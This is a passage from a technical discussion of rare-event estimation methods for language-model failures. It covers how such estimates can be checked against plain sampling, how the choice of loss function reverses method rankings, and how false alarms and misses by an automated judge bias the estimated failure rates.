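GA-AMLS can reuse its recorded activations across many target tokens, and with 256 targets, recording them takes 256 model calls per token. Tuning took more work. Parulekar and Liu compared several kinds of local move and several fitted distributions on 100 tokens more common than the targets, and an evaluator with a new model would first have to measure the rates of such tokens. Each estimate also takes 300 to 400 times as long as one from Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the older method that extrapolates from activations.

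RareTrap's unfinished run on Qwen3-14B, with 100 dimensions, took 5,500 queries. Its first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, so one level made no progress. The same number of plain queries would at least have given an upper bound on the failure probability, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ if none produced a failure. Repeating a run also takes more queries, but an evaluator can average the results. For Weighted Ensemble, 40 runs of the cabinet test took 573,440 samples, and their average has an error of about 25%, compared with about 38% for plain sampling with the same number of samples.

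### Checking an estimate that plain sampling cannot reach

The most direct check on a new method is to measure the same rate by plain sampling, but this takes too many queries at the low rates where the method is useful. The check is therefore feasible only at rates where plain sampling would have been enough.

A plain sample too small to confirm an estimate can still show that it is too low. Suppose a method reports a rate of 10⁻⁷, and the evaluator already has 100,000 ordinary outputs. If the estimate is right, there is only a 1% chance that these contain any failures, so finding one is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. Finding none doesn't confirm the estimate, since a rate of 10⁻⁶ would also give no failures about 90% of the time.

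Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling where failures were common enough to count. Such a comparison can catch programming errors and badly behaved chains. But a 95% confidence interval from 11 failures runs from half the measured rate to 1.8 times it, so the comparison is not very precise. It also can't show that RareTrap estimates rarer failures equally well. For GA-AMLS, a tail tuned on common tokens was badly wrong for some rarer ones.

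Even the reference estimates from 4.3 billion prompts are noisy for the rarest tokens. Their relative standard error is about 5% at a rate of 10⁻⁷, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 48% at 10⁻⁹.

Selecting tokens by their reference rate makes the noise worse. Parulekar and Liu took tokens with a reference rate of at least 10⁻⁹, which means five hits or more. A token whose true rate is half that threshold has about a 7% chance of getting five hits by luck. Its reference rate is then more than twice its true rate, so a perfect estimate counts as too low. This can't explain thousandfold errors, but it can affect close comparisons between methods. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, some rankings changed, mainly on the two-layer model.

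More importantly, results for single tokens in such small models may not carry over to harmful answers from large ones. Parulekar and Liu say the method is untested at modern scale.

Yang and colleagues calculated excellent reference rates for some events from token probabilities, but nobody needs Iterative Unalignment for events whose rates can be calculated this way. Their error was 0.74% with about a million outputs, which suggests that about 5,500 would be enough for an error of 10%, far fewer than the 38,400 used in training.

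This does not make the test unfair, because Yang and colleagues gave Iterative Unalignment only the yes-or-no result of each output when it made its estimates. But the shortcut works because the event is so simple. It works less well for three tokens in order, since the first two must appear before the probability of the third is informative. For the profanity classifier, Yang and colleagues had to count failures, and no comparable calculation exists for a harmful answer graded by a language model. Even for the single-token tests, training, evaluation and references together took about 25 million passes through the models, each on a batch of 128 texts.

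Repeated runs can agree and still share the same bias. In Parulekar and Liu's test, the difference between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in GA-AMLS's error.

Comparing methods that rely on different assumptions can expose a bad estimate. An evaluator who got 10⁻⁶ from Quadratic Logit Decomposition and zero from a prompt search would know that at least one was badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods could miss an unusual kind of failure.

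### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Even with good reference values, researchers have to choose how to score errors. Ordinary squared error doesn't work because it barely penalizes large relative errors on very small rates. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ as zero is off by only 10⁻⁹, so it counts less than a 1% error on a rate of 10⁻⁵, which is off by 10⁻⁷.

Dividing by the true rate first penalizes large overestimates much more than underestimates. The squared relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 1, while an estimate 10 times too high scores 81 and one 100 times too high scores 9,801. A program that always returned zero would score 1, while plain sampling with 1,000 outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ would score 100 on average, although it is unbiased. Yang and colleagues found that their estimates for a token with a rate near 10⁻¹⁰ were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet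 this token showed the largest improvement over plain sampling in squared relative error.

Wu and Hilton's loss punishes underestimates heavily, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, which is why they had to adjust their estimates first. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that needs no such adjustment. For a true rate p and an estimate p̂, it is

L = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

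The integral adds up the distance from the true rate along the way to the estimate, and gives more weight to values near zero. A larger α makes underestimates more expensive. The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same at every rate. With ε = 0, setting α to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and setting it to 1.5 treats too high and too low alike:

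| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Suppose one method's estimates are always 30 times too high, while another's are exactly right nine times out of ten and 1,000 times too low otherwise. With α = 1.5, the average loss is 7.3 for the first method and 5.9 for the second, so the second is ranked better. With α = 2, the losses are 2.4 and 99, and the ranking reverses.

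The same reversal explains why GA-AMLS beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition in Parulekar and Liu's symmetric comparison, which used α = 1.5, but lost to it in the lopsided one. With α = 2, GA-AMLS had losses of 670, 20,500 and 4,550 on the one-, two- and four-layer models, compared with 8, 2,020 and 860 for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods, around 2 for monitoring a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. For audits they also suggest giving extra weight to the rarest events, although the reference values for these events are the noisiest.

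Evaluators who fear underestimates have good reason to penalise them, but a strongly lopsided loss also rewards always guessing high. Every token in this test had a reference rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Answering 10⁻⁵ for all of them would give a loss of at most 8.2 per token with α = 2, far below both methods' averages on the two larger models. The symmetric loss has a similar weakness, because answering 10⁻⁷ every time would give a loss of at most 16.2 per token with α = 1.5, while the lowest average for any method on any of the three models was 17.3.

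These constant answers work only because the guesser knows the range of the benchmark, and they would be useless for telling a safe model from a dangerous one. But they show that a few very large errors dominate the averages. GA-AMLS had losses below 16.2 on many individual prompt distributions, some as low as 6.2, but higher losses on the others raised its average.

Yang and colleagues measure the error that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, which limits the influence of extreme errors. They calculate each error as |log₁₀(p̂/p)|, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method fails on this measure if more than 5% of its runs return zero.

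This measure is easy to interpret and stays stable with a few hundred repetitions. But it doesn't account for the size of the worst 5% of errors, and a factor of ten is a loose standard. A proposal model that misses 80% of the failure probability gives estimates about five times too low, which would pass. Calculating the measure also requires the true rate, so evaluators can use it to grade methods on a benchmark but not to check how good a new estimate is.

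### When the judge is wrong

All these comparisons assume the judge's verdicts are correct. A method and its plain-sampling reference normally use the same judge, so their estimates can agree closely and both be wrong about how often the model does harm. RareTrap's length test avoids this problem because counting tokens requires no judgement, but most harmful behaviour has no such test.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one harmless output in 1,000. The share of flagged outputs is then

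10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻³,

about 100 times the true failure rate. More samples make the estimate settle more firmly on this wrong number, whether they come from plain sampling or subset simulation.

Subset simulation would also stop too early. With 1,000 samples per level, two thresholds bring the run to the top 1% of outputs, where about 101 of the samples are flagged. The algorithm then stops, although on average only one of the 101 is a real failure. A graded judge lets the run continue to higher scores, but this helps only if real failures score higher than false alarms. If the judge gives its highest scores to harmless outputs that contain alarming words, each new level will contain fewer real failures.

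People or a better judge can recheck the flagged outputs. For subset simulation, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by the share of flagged samples that are real failures. For importance sampling or Weighted Ensemble, the evaluator adds up only the weights of the confirmed failures. This removes the bias from false alarms, but the number of checks needed depends on how common they are. If half the flagged outputs are real failures, about 100 independent checks give the share with a relative error of 10%. If only one in 101 is, the same precision takes about 10,000 checks. Subset simulation would need more because samples from the same chain resemble one another.

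Improving the judge before the run takes less work. Reducing its false-alarm rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ would cut the rechecking about a hundredfold. But to confirm a rate that low, the evaluator would need about 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarm, by the 3/n rule. A two-stage judge can avoid some of this work. A model that needs little compute scores every output, and a more careful one checks only the outputs that the first one flags.

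Failures that the judge misses are harder to correct for. If it misses 30% of real failures and the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, someone would have to read about 330,000 ordinary outputs labelled harmless to find one. Subset simulation will have discarded most of these failures at early levels if they had low scores, so rechecking the final samples can't recover them. An importance-sampling proposal trained with the same judge may also produce them less often.

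The evaluator can test the judge on failures from red-teaming. If the judge catches 70 out of 100, dividing the estimate by 0.7 corrects for the failures it misses, provided that failures in ordinary use are equally easy to recognise. That assumption is doubtful, since red teams also tend to use judges to decide which attempts succeeded.

Rechecking the samples just below the final threshold can also help. If the overlooked failures all score in the top 1% of outputs, about one in 3,300 samples at that level is an overlooked failure, compared with one in 330,000 among ordinary outputs. This works when the judge gives a harmful answer a high score that still falls below the threshold. Failures that the judge scores as completely harmless are no easier to find at any level of the run than among ordinary outputs.
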